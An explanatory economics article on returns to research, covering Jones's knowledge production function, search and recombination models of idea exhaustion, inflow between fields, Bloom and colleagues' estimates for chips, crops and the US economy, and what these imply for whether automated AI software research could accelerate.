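# Returns to research within one field and across the economy, and which apply to AI software

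## How existing knowledge affects the pace of new research

Economists use "returns to research" to mean the technological progress that a given increase in research effort brings. Returns differ between fields. A field can use up its easy ideas, so that each further advance takes more effort than the last. It can also gain new ideas from outside, as many fields do from mathematics and faster computers. How quickly research gets harder therefore depends partly on whether one measures a single field or many fields together.

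The subject now matters more in practice because of AI software, meaning everything that makes AI better on given chips, such as algorithms, training methods and data preparation. AI systems already do a growing share of the research that improves this software. If they did all of it, better software would supply more research labour, which would improve the software further. This loop could speed up on its own, or slow down as good ideas became scarce. Most attempts to work out which would happen start from a short equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

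### The equation

Jones was correcting an earlier family of growth models, the best known of them by Paul Romer (1990). In Romer's model the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that doubled its research workforce would double its growth rate for good. Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, summarises his objection: the record of the industrial economies does not fit this prediction. US growth rates, he notes there, show no large persistent changes. He kept most of Romer's model and altered the knowledge production function, the equation that gives the rate of new discovery from research effort and the knowledge already held:

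growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, it is usually total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of labour and capital combined; for a computer program, it might be the amount of work done per unit of computing. The growth rate is proportional, so 0.05 means that A rises by 5% a year. E is research effort, which economists measure in researchers or spending. The constant θ sets the general pace of growth and adjusts for the choice of units.

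λ, the parallel-effort exponent, measures how much the pace of discovery rises when more people work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make discoveries twice as fast. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, suggests that λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.5, a field needs four times the researchers to double its pace.

β, the difficulty exponent, gives the effect of what the field already knows. When β is above zero, a higher A means slower proportional growth for the same effort. Romer's model is the special case in which β is zero and λ is one, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out.

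### Two opposite effects in one exponent

Past discoveries can help later research or hinder it. To see both effects, multiply the equation through by A, which turns the proportional growth rate into the amount of new knowledge per year:

new knowledge per year = θ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent on A is now 1 − β, the feedback exponent, which Jones writes as φ. If it is positive, a larger stock of knowledge makes each researcher more productive, as the periodic table does for chemists. Jones calls this standing on shoulders. If it is negative, research productivity falls as discoveries accumulate, because people tend to find the obvious ideas first and nobody can find the same idea twice. Economists call this fishing out. Jones compares it to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where every catch makes the next one harder.

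Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists two easy gains that AI research has also used up. Developers removed duplicated text from web training data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both steps helped a good deal, but a developer can make each gain only once.

Both effects operate in any real field, and the feedback exponent β is their sum. If standing on shoulders contributes +0.9 and fishing out contributes −0.4, β is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the contributions are +0.6 and −0.1. Two such fields would follow the same path, although the first is losing its easy ideas much faster and making up for it with better tools. A researcher therefore cannot use an estimate of β alone to distinguish the two fields.

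Existing knowledge can help research even as percentage growth becomes harder to sustain. If a field with β = 0.5 improves its technology fourfold while the number of researchers stays the same, the feedback exponent is 0.5, so new knowledge per year doubles (4^0.5 = 2). But the stock of knowledge is now four times as large, so the percentage growth rate halves. With β = 1.5, the feedback exponent is −0.5, and the same fourfold improvement halves the yearly amount of new knowledge and cuts the growth rate to an eighth. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth stays constant only if β = 0 and slows if β is above zero.

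### Balanced growth and the returns to research

In practice research effort has not stayed constant. It has grown, and this is how technology can improve at a steady percentage rate although β is above zero. On a balanced growth path every quantity grows at its own constant rate, and the equation fixes how the rates are related. Take logarithms of both sides and differentiate with respect to time. Writing g for a growth rate, the result is:

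growth rate of g_A = λ · g_E − β · g_A

Growing effort pushes the pace of progress up, and accumulated difficulty pulls it down. On a balanced path g_A is constant, so the left side is zero and the two terms on the right must be equal. Hence

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

The path is also stable when effort grows at a steady rate. If technology is improving faster than the rate given by the formula, the difficulty term outweighs the effort term and progress slows. Progress picks up if technology is improving more slowly than that rate. The correction is quicker when effort grows faster.

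The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times a field's technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used the ratio in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and it has become the standard summary of a field.

If research effort grows by 7% a year, it doubles about every ten years. In a field with r = 0.5, technology then grows by 3.5% a year and doubles about every twenty years, so effort has to quadruple for each doubling of the technology. In a field with r = 2, technology grows by 14% a year and doubles about every five years, so effort has to grow only by a factor of about 1.4 for each doubling. Ideas are getting harder to find in both fields, since β is positive in both, and technology growth would slow in both if the number of researchers stopped growing.

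Jones concluded that across a whole economy, research effort cannot grow faster than the population forever, because the share of people doing research cannot exceed one. In the simplest version of his model, where λ equals one and a fixed share of the population does research, the long-run growth rate of technology is the population growth rate divided by β. If a government moves a larger share of people into research, technology grows faster for a time and reaches a permanently higher level, but its long-run growth rate does not change.

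When growth is not on a balanced path, Erdil and colleagues solve the equation directly by separating the variables and integrating. They find that technology raised to the power β, A^β, rises in proportion to the running total of E^λ, which is all past research effort adjusted for duplication. When effort is constant, this total rises linearly, and the growth rate of A falls towards zero without reaching it.

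### When AI does all the research

The value r = 1 is a threshold only when the technology itself does the research. When people do the research, a field with r = 0.9 looks much like one with r = 1.1.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, and that the stock of chips they run on never changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, sets the case out this way. Let A be the amount of research work, in human-equivalent hours, that AI can do with a given quantity of computing. Total effort is then this efficiency times the stock of chips c, or E = c · A. Put that into the equation and it becomes

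growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), lowers it if λ is smaller, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three cases to describe AI progress after full automation. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at its present rate if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

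Each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of technology, and under full automation, each doubling of technology also doubles research effort. When r is above 1, a doubling of effort therefore leads to more than one further doubling of effort.

The two example fields now behave quite differently. The table shows how many years each doubling of the technology takes, assuming the first takes one year in both fields. The field with r = 0.5 has λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and the field with r = 2 has λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

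| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| r = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| r = 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. Economists call this explosive growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. No real technology can do that, so some part of the equation must stop holding before then, and λ is a likely candidate. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the objection that a constant λ assumes research can be split among ever more workers without limit. Where economists have been able to measure λ, they have done so on human workforces of ordinary size, so extending it to a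 vastly larger automated workforce is a guess.

The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable, which Tadepalli thinks is implausible for AI research. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

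The step E = c · A also assumes that research labour rises in proportion to whatever A measures. Tadepalli relaxes this assumption by adding an exponent η, the percentage by which research work per unit of computing rises when technology rises by 1%. λη/β must then exceed 1, so a measure of progress with η below 1 needs a higher λ/β to reach the threshold.

AI research uses chips to run experiments as well as AI researchers, and better software may not much reduce the compute that experiments need. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives conditions for explosive growth that depend on whether labour can replace experiments. If it readily can, the condition is φ + λ > 1, or equivalently λ > β, where β = 1 − φ. If it cannot, the condition is φ > 1, which makes β negative. Proportional progress would then get easier as knowledge accumulates, and even a constant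 team of human researchers would produce an explosion. This condition cannot hold if ideas are getting harder to find. Whether AI software can improve explosively therefore depends on how far labour can replace experiments, as well as on whether r exceeds 1.

Assuming a fixed stock of chips has the opposite effect. If companies kept adding chips, effort would grow faster than A, and progress could keep its pace even with r below 1.

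### The same equation at different levels

The threshold for r also changes when the feedback loop runs through something other than software. Erdil and colleagues model an economy in which research uses capital and people reinvest part of the economy's output as new capital. Growth becomes explosive when r + α exceeds 1, where α is the exponent on capital in the production of ordinary goods. If α is one third, r need only exceed two thirds. So an r for the whole economy measures something different from an r for one kind of software, and it also has a different threshold.

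The equation doesn't specify how large a field has to be. Researchers have fitted it to a single chess program, computer chips, farm crops and the entire US economy, and the exponents differ widely. For Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r is about 0.83. Estimates of r for US TFP are much lower, at around 0.3. For chips, r is much higher. According to the summary of the 2020 paper on Jones's page, keeping up the two-yearly doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of research effort, compared with about twenty doublings of density.

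Part of the spread in the estimates may be real, since some fields have more left to discover than others. But the equation has only one A and one E, and no term for what a field learns from other fields. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions. Erdil and colleagues measure effort by the number of Stockfish's own tests, which leaves out the decades of earlier work on neural networks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several research sectors that contribute to one another's progress. In the one-field version, the effect of outside knowledge is absorbed into the estimates of θ, λ and β, and how much is absorbed depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the field.

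## How a field runs out of easy ideas and how other fields replenish it

The knowledge production function describes how fast research gets harder, but not why. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, by the agricultural economists Evenson and Kislev (1976), offers one explanation, drawn from the history of sugarcane. It models plant breeding as a search. The breeder grows a batch of seedlings, measures the yield of each and keeps the best. Farmers switch to that seedling only if it beats the variety they already plant; otherwise, the breeder tries again. Each seedling's yield is a random draw from a distribution, which describes the yields that the breeder's plants and methods can produce and how rare each one is.

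The best yield becomes harder to beat as the search goes on, even though the distribution stays the same. After K draws, the next draw has about a 1/K chance of being the best so far. Similarly, in a steady climate, the hundredth year of measurements has a one in a hundred chance of being the hottest so far. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that the rule holds for practically any continuous distribution once K is large. A team that makes 100 draws a year can therefore expect about 1.4 improvements in the three years between its 100th and 400th draws, and another 1.4 in the twelve years between its 400th and 1,600th.

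*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) builds a model of economic growth on this kind of search to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, an invention gets a patent only if it beats every earlier technique for making the same product. With a fixed number of researchers, patents would become steadily rarer. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, the additional attempts make up for the falling odds that each one succeeds, and the flow of patents stays level.

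A search can also stop altogether. The expected gain from one more trial shrinks as the best variety improves, and research ends once that gain is worth less than the trial costs. Evenson and Kislev then call the distribution "technologically exhausted". Better varieties may still exist, and breeders would resume looking for them if trials became cheaper. Faster chips can likewise reopen lines of AI research by making experiments cheaper.

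### How the shape of the tail matters

The 1/K rule gives the number of improvements but not their size, which depends on how quickly very good ideas become rare in the upper tail of the distribution. The table compares three tails. For each number of draws K, it gives the level that one draw in K exceeds, which is a rough guide to the best result after K draws. All three columns start at 10 at K = 100.

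| Total draws | Power-law tail, exponent 2 | Exponential tail | Ceiling at 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 |
| 400 | 20 | 13 | 10.08 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 10.09 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 19 | 10.10 |

In a power-law tail with exponent 2, an idea that is twice as good is four times as rare, so quadrupling the number of draws always doubles the best result. In the exponential tail, ideas become ten times rarer with every 5 units of quality, so quadrupling the draws adds 3 units each time, a shrinking percentage of the best result so far. In the last column, every value between 0 and 10.1 is equally likely, so after 100 draws the best result is already close to the maximum and more draws can add almost nothing.

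The power-law column fits the knowledge production function exactly, because the square of the best result rises in proportion to total draws, just as A^β rises in proportion to total past effort when λ is 1. So β equals the tail exponent, here 2, and the returns to research r are 0.5. With the exponential tail, β has no fixed value, because raising the best result from 10 to 20 takes a hundred times as many draws, and raising it from 20 to 40 takes ten thousand times as many. An economist who fits a single β to a field's history implicitly assumes a power-law tail. If the real tail is thinner, the estimate will understate how hard later doublings will be.

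Kortum proves that only a power-law (Pareto) tail turns a steady flow of patents into steady percentage growth. If the exponent is 2, one in four improvements at least doubles the previous best, whether that best is 10 or 10,000. With the exponential tail in the table, one in a hundred improvements at least doubles a best of 10, but only one in ten thousand at least doubles a best of 20.

The tail that Kortum needs to match the data is much thinner than the one in the table. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), which presents an earlier version of the model, notes that in econometric estimates a 1% rise in all accumulated research generally raises productivity by less than 0.1%. That implies a tail exponent above 10, so doubling the technology takes more than a thousand times as many draws. With parameters like these, industrial research accounts for only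 10–20% of observed productivity growth. To keep the model simple, Kortum left out how one discovery helps other research. He suggested that a natural way to add this would be to let successful research create general knowledge that shifts the distributions.

### How outside discoveries shift the distribution

Evenson and Kislev's model already includes such shifts. Applied research draws results from a distribution, and basic research can raise that distribution's average, widen its spread, or open up a new distribution. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines widened the spread when it collected 15,000 rice varieties for breeders to search.

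After 1,600 draws, the field with the exponential tail has a best result of 16, and the next draw has a 1 in 1,600 chance of beating it. If a discovery made elsewhere now adds 10 units to every future draw, one draw in 16 will beat the old best, and 100 draws will bring the best result to about 20. Without the discovery, reaching 20 would have taken about 8,400 more draws. The field then starts to run out of easy ideas again. Reaching 25 takes ten times as many draws from the new distribution as reaching 20 did, and each further 5 units multiplies the number of draws by ten.

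If such shifts continue, they determine how fast the field improves in the long run. Evenson and Kislev show that when basic research raises the distribution by the same amount every year and the number of trials stays constant, the technology in use eventually improves by that amount per year on average. Extra trials narrow the gap between the technology in use and what basic knowledge makes possible, but they don't change the long-run rate of improvement. In the example, doubling the yearly number of trials would give a one-time increase of about 1.5 units in the best result.

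This complicates any estimate based on a field's own history. Such a field depends on inflow, which is knowledge made in one field that makes research in another more productive. Its gains would dwindle if the shifts stopped, but an economist would see constant yearly gains from a constant number of trials and put its feedback exponent at zero.

Real research fields sometimes go for long periods without getting harder. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy reports that research effort on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long stretches while yields grew at a steady rate. For corn and soybeans, effort rose at least sixfold and yields grew no faster. A steady inflow of ideas from other fields could explain the pattern in cotton and wheat, though yield figures alone cannot confirm it.

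### Sugarcane in Barbados

Sugarcane breeding, the case that first suggested the search model, also shows how a field can stall and revive. Growers originally multiplied their plants from existing canes, without knowing that cane could reproduce sexually. New varieties appeared only through rare natural crossings. Then researchers discovered how to make cane flower and set seed, and breeders could raise seedlings from random crosses and pick the best.

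A research station in Barbados used random crosses to breed new plant varieties from 1880 to 1939. It released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 its breeders started a second programme, choosing the parent plants for particular traits. This programme produced 14 commercially important varieties by 1939, while the random crosses produced one important variety and three minor ones over roughly the same years.

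The new method also reduced the number of seedlings that the breeders had to test. Between 1929 and 1939, the older programme needed about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety. The new one needed about 1,800 for each of its first five successes and about 2,700 for each of the next nine. So the new method made the search about seven times more productive at first, but the search was getting harder again within a decade. Because the two programmes ran at the same station in the same years, differences in local climate cannot explain the gap. The Barbados record is strong evidence that a new distribution can revive a field, but Evenson and Kislev do not say whether the new method came from outside sugarcane breeding.

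### Where new opportunities come from

The source is clearer in the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties in developing countries from the mid-1960s. International research centres supplied national breeding programmes with new parent plants. *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Kislev, 2005) calls this "recharge". The centres employed less than 5% of the scientists, but 36% of the new varieties came from crosses the centres made. Another 20% came from national crosses with at least one parent from a centre.

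Evenson and Kislev then estimated what determined how many varieties national programmes produced in five crops between 1965 and 1996. In the pooled results, having 10% more breeders was associated with about 4.5% more varieties, so returns to adding breeders alone diminished strongly. A 10% larger stock of international varieties was associated with nearly 4% more, and a 10% larger stock of national varieties with a little over 1% more. Together these come to almost 10%, so a country that increased its breeders and both stocks of varieties at the same rate faced almost no diminishing returns.

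These figures may overstate the inflow. Evenson and Kislev counted only the international varieties that a country had released, so a country that approves new varieties readily would score high on both sides of the comparison. The inflow also depends on how one defines the field. The international centres' discoveries come from outside any single country's breeding programme, but they are the field's own work if the field is plant breeding worldwide.

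Outside agriculture, Klevorick, Levin and colleagues (1995), in *On the sources and significance of interindustry differences in technological opportunities*, looked at where industries get their new possibilities. They distinguish three sources:

- advances in scientific understanding and technique
- technology from other industries and from other institutions, private or governmental
- the industry's own earlier advances

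"Standing on shoulders" means that an industry's own advances help its later research. If the field is defined as that industry, help from science and from other industries' technology counts as inflow.

Klevorick and colleagues used the Yale Survey on Industrial Research and Development, which asked research managers at American companies about these sources. They found that industries differ in which sources they rely on and how strong those sources are. These differences help explain why some industries spend more on research and advance faster than others. If two industries' own ideas run out equally fast, the one with better suppliers of knowledge can still have higher returns to research. Managers' ratings measure each source's contribution only roughly, and later researchers have used patent citations to trace the flow of knowledge between particular fields.

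### Combining old ideas

A field may also be able to replenish itself by combining ideas it already has. In *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), new ideas come from combining old ones in new ways, much as an agricultural research station develops new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. One example is Thomas Edison's plan for lighting homes, which combined his electric lamp with the existing idea of a gas distribution network.

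The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. Doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. Suppose that one untried pair in a thousand yields a useful idea and that testing pairs takes no resources. In a field with 500 ideas, each new idea creates 500 new pairs, which lead to half a further idea on average, so the chain soon ends. In a field with 2,000 ideas, each new idea leads to two more, and the number of ideas grows faster and faster. A process like this can produce a long period of slow growth followed by explosive growth. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Weitzman remarked in passing that this pattern seems to fit the history of innovation.

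But testing pairs takes resources. If the same field can test only 10,000 pairs a year, it gets ten new ideas a year, whether it has a million untried pairs or a billion. The yearly number of new ideas no longer depends on how many the field already has, so its feedback exponent is zero and β is 1. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

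Jones combines Weitzman's approach, in which pairs either work or fail, with the search models, in which draws vary in quality. He sees no particular reason why ideas should have the power-law tail that Kortum's model requires, and asks whether combinations could sustain growth with a thinner tail. In his model, ideas are recipes, and a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. Each recipe is a draw from the distribution, and most will be useless.

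With the exponential tail from the table, each extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes and adds about 1.5 units to the best result. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes, with a best result of 15, and twenty make about a million, with a best result of 30. The best result is proportional to the number of ingredients, so if that number grows by 2% a year, technology does too. Without combinations, steady percentage growth in the number of draws would add a constant amount to the best result each year, and the growth rate would fall towards zero.

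Combinations can therefore offset exhaustion even when the tail is thin, provided that researchers learn how good the new recipes are. This is hard because going from 20 to 40 ingredients multiplies the number of recipes by about a million. Jones assumes that researchers can add ingredients at a steadily growing rate and learn the quality of every recipe. If they had to test each recipe separately, no workforce could keep up, and progress would fall back to the slow pace of the exponential tail. His result is more plausible where theory lets researchers rule out whole classes of recipes at once. Adding combinations doesn't help if the distribution has a ceiling and the field is already close to it.

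Jones's model and Kortum's differ on whether steady growth requires a rising number of valuable ideas each year. In Kortum's model, ideas follow a power law, so new ones are large percentage improvements and a constant number each year is enough. In Jones's model, which combines ideas, the distribution has a thin tail, so the improvements are small and the number has to keep rising. Jones reports that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which supports his model. Kortum had found little trend in domestic patenting in the US, but his data end around 1990 and leave out patents from abroad. Patent counts are weak evidence anyway, because they also depend on how readily inventors apply for patents.

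### AI and the distance between ideas

AI might ease the limit that Weitzman identified, since it can search for promising combinations and help researchers with unfamiliar subjects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how this would change which ideas companies choose to combine. In the paper, the distance between two ideas is how dissimilar they are. One of its examples of a distant combination comes from the Hubble Space Telescope, whose first images were blurred. Scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which medicine later adopted for early screening.

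In the model, a company chooses how distant a combination to attempt. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they do. A company that succeeds earns monopoly profits until a rival's innovation replaces its own. AI performs a share of the research tasks, and Bazzichi and colleagues assume that a larger share makes every combination easier, especially distant ones.

AI also helps a company's rivals, so innovations replace one another faster and each monopoly is shorter. Distant discoveries shorten it further, because they open up more opportunities for later researchers, which draws in competitors. In the baseline simulation, companies therefore attempt more distant combinations only until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and then turn back towards nearer ones. Knowledge still grows faster as automation continues, because discoveries come more often. With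 a second set of parameters, in which distant discoveries bring larger gains and attract more competition, companies attempt the most distant combinations when AI does about 25% of the tasks. Knowledge grows fastest when AI does about 70% of them, and further automation slows its growth.

Bazzichi and colleagues chose these parameters for illustration rather than estimating them, so the percentages are not forecasts. The retreat to nearer ideas also depends on competition. If distant discoveries opened up no more opportunities for later researchers than near ones did, more automation would never make companies choose nearer combinations. The model has no fishing out, because a discovery at a given distance raises knowledge by the same percentage however much people already know. In effect, β is zero. The model can show how AI might change the direction of research, but not whether new combinations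 would arrive fast enough to make up for exhausted ones.

Early evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows or broadens what scientists study. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. They also cite work by Hill and Stein, which found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures.

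## Choosing the field's boundary and the unit of progress

Where an economist draws a field's boundary determines whether a discovery counts as inflow or as the field's own work. The economist also chooses a unit of progress, such as yield per acre or the value of the harvest per worker. Both choices affect the difficulty exponent β, even when the researchers and their discoveries stay the same.

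### Fields that learn from one another

Imagine many identical fields, each of which learns from all the others. To include this inflow, multiply the knowledge production function by the technology of every other field, raised to its inflow exponent φ. If the other fields all share one level of technology, B, these factors combine into one:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β) · B^Φ

Here A is the technology of the field in question, and Φ, the total inflow exponent, is the sum of the separate φs. If only this field advances, B stays constant and the difficulty exponent is β. If all the fields advance together, B always equals A, and the two powers merge:

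growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−(β − Φ))

The effective difficulty is now β − Φ. Suppose λ is 1, β is 1.5 and Φ is 0.9. Then r is 1/1.5, or 0.67, for a field that advances alone, and 1/0.6, or 1.67, when all the fields advance together. After its technology doubles, a field advancing alone needs 2.8 times as many researchers to keep its pace, while each field needs only 1.5 times as many if they all double together.

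An economist can also draw the boundary around only some of the fields. If half of each field's inflow comes from fields that advance with it, and the others stand still, the effective difficulty is 1.05 and r is 0.95. With these numbers, r rises above 1 once the advancing fields supply about 56% of the inflow. Real fields are unequal, so it also matters which ones advance.

A field's own history will not usually reveal the higher difficulty of 1.5, because finding it requires a separate measure of the inflow. If the fields advanced together, an economist who compares one field's effort with its progress will find 0.6, because the inflow continued throughout. So if every field used the same unit, research across the whole economy should look no harder than research in a typical field.

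### Changing the unit

Suppose that an economist measures progress by productivity, Z, instead of by the technology itself, and that Z = A^τ. The exponent τ is the percentage by which productivity rises when the technology improves by 1%. Z then grows τ times as fast as A. Replacing A with Z^(1/τ) in the original equation gives

growth rate of Z = τθ · E^λ · Z^(−β/τ)

The difficulty exponent has changed from β to β/τ. For computer chips, β is about 0.2 when the unit is the number of transistors on a chip. If τ were 0.03, a value chosen only for illustration, each doubling of the transistor count would raise productivity by about 2%. The difficulty exponent for the same research would then be 0.2/0.03, or about 6.7.

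With λ at 1, r falls from 5 to 0.15, but both values describe the same events. In the long run, doubling research effort doubles chip density five times, a 32-fold improvement, which raises productivity by about 11%. Changing the unit can change the size of β, but it cannot turn a field that is getting harder into one that is getting easier.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

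In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) applied one method to chips, crops, medicine, companies and the US economy. The method, which they had set out in a 2017 working paper with the same title, divides the percentage growth of a technology by the research effort in the same period. They call the result research productivity. Romer's model and many later ones assume that it stays constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title, because the test concerns percentage growth.

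They measure effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which they take to be the average income of American men with at least four years of college. As the OECD explains, this gives the number of scientists the budget could pay for if it all went on salaries. It is not a headcount, since laboratories also buy equipment and materials.

Dividing spending by wages matters because pay rises as technology improves. If pay grows 2% a year faster than prices, a laboratory with a fixed staff costs 2.2 times as much in real terms after forty years, so adjusting its budget only for prices would make its effort seem to have more than doubled. Measuring effort by spending also gives less weight to less talented researchers, if they earn less. But more people now go to college, so the average graduate may be less able than before. Graduate wages would then understate how much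 the pay of equally able people has risen, and dividing by them would overstate the growth of effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations with economic output per person instead of the wage and found similar results.

The last step is to calculate β. When λ is 1 in the knowledge production function, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so β is the yearly percentage fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. If λ were three quarters and growth were steady, every β would be three quarters as large, but r would not change.

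### The results

The table gives the main figures, with r calculated for λ = 1.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
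| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | none |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | about −5% | 3.1 | 0.32 |

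For chips, Bloom and colleagues assumed that density grew by a steady 35% a year. The 18-fold rise in research effort depends on whose research they counted. It adds up the spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. When they weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the rise was only 8-fold. For Intel alone it was 347-fold, which would raise β from 0.2 to about 0.4. But Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so much of this increase reflects its growing share of the work, and comparing its effort with the whole industry's progress makes research look harder than it was.

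Crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year, while effort on seed research rose between 6-fold and 23-fold. The results depend heavily on whether research effort includes crop protection, such as the development of herbicides and pesticides. Effort on cotton rose more than tenfold counting seed research alone, but only 1.7-fold with crop protection included. The yields are the same in both cases, but including crop protection lowers β from 2.5 to −0.9, which would mean cotton research got easier.

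In medicine, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year showed little trend while spending on drug research rose steeply. Research productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered. For individual diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of scientific publications and output by the years of life saved. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each publication of a clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over one.

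They gave no β for medicine, because health does not improve by a steady percentage. US life expectancy at birth has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so its percentage growth has slowed. Measuring the fall in death rates instead would give different percentages, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one measure to the other.

The data on companies are broader but cruder. Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker as measures of new ideas, though all of these can rise for other reasons. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.9 to 1.8, depending on the measure. Fewer than 5% of the companies had roughly constant research productivity.

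Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. The working paper put β at 3.4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.1 and a later revision to 2.4. The revision would raise r from 0.32 to 0.42.

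### Why chips look easier than the economy

β is about 15 times higher for the economy than for chips, which suggests that inflow isn't the only difference between these estimates. If it were, the economy should have a lower β than most single fields, because it contains chips and most of the fields that chip research learns from, and inflow between them happens inside the boundary.

The difference in β comes almost entirely from how fast the technology grew. Research productivity fell at similar rates, by 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% for the economy. But β is that rate of decline divided by the technology's growth rate, which was 35% a year for chip density and about 1.5% for the economy's TFP.

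Bloom and colleagues conclude that chip research has the weakest diminishing returns of all their cases. They argue that its productivity fell quickly because companies expanded research so quickly. Many industries use chips, so demand for better ones made the expansion worthwhile.

The choice of unit could also explain the gap, since a chip with twice as many transistors isn't worth twice as much to the economy. If each doubling of density raised productivity by 4.6%, τ would be about 0.065, and chips would have the same β as the economy. Chip research would be easier than research in general if each doubling raised productivity by more than that, and harder if it raised productivity by less. At the illustrative 2%, it would be about twice as hard. The figures in the table don't show how much of the gap is due to measurement, because that depends on the economic value of chip density, which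 Bloom and colleagues did not estimate.

Inflow and the choice of unit can also have opposite effects on β. In the earlier example of identical fields with β = 1.5 and Φ = 0.9, if productivity rises by 0.2% when every field improves by 1%, the economy's β in terms of productivity is (1.5 − 0.9)/0.2, or 3. That is twice the β of one field advancing alone, even though inflow makes research easier. In slides on their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) give an average β of 4.8 for crops. This is higher than the figure for the economy, as we would expect with inflow, but the comparison is not good evidence of inflow because yield per acre and TFP are different units.

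### What counts as an idea

A short commentary, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. The choice matters a great deal for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, percentage growth in density per researcher fell 18-fold, but density itself rose about three-million-fold, so the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip per year rose more than 150,000-fold. Percentages are still the natural choice for studying whether exponential growth can continue, but they don't directly count discoveries.

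Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used patents as the unit instead. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose on average. After controlling for research inputs, they found no systematic evidence of a long-term decline in patenting.

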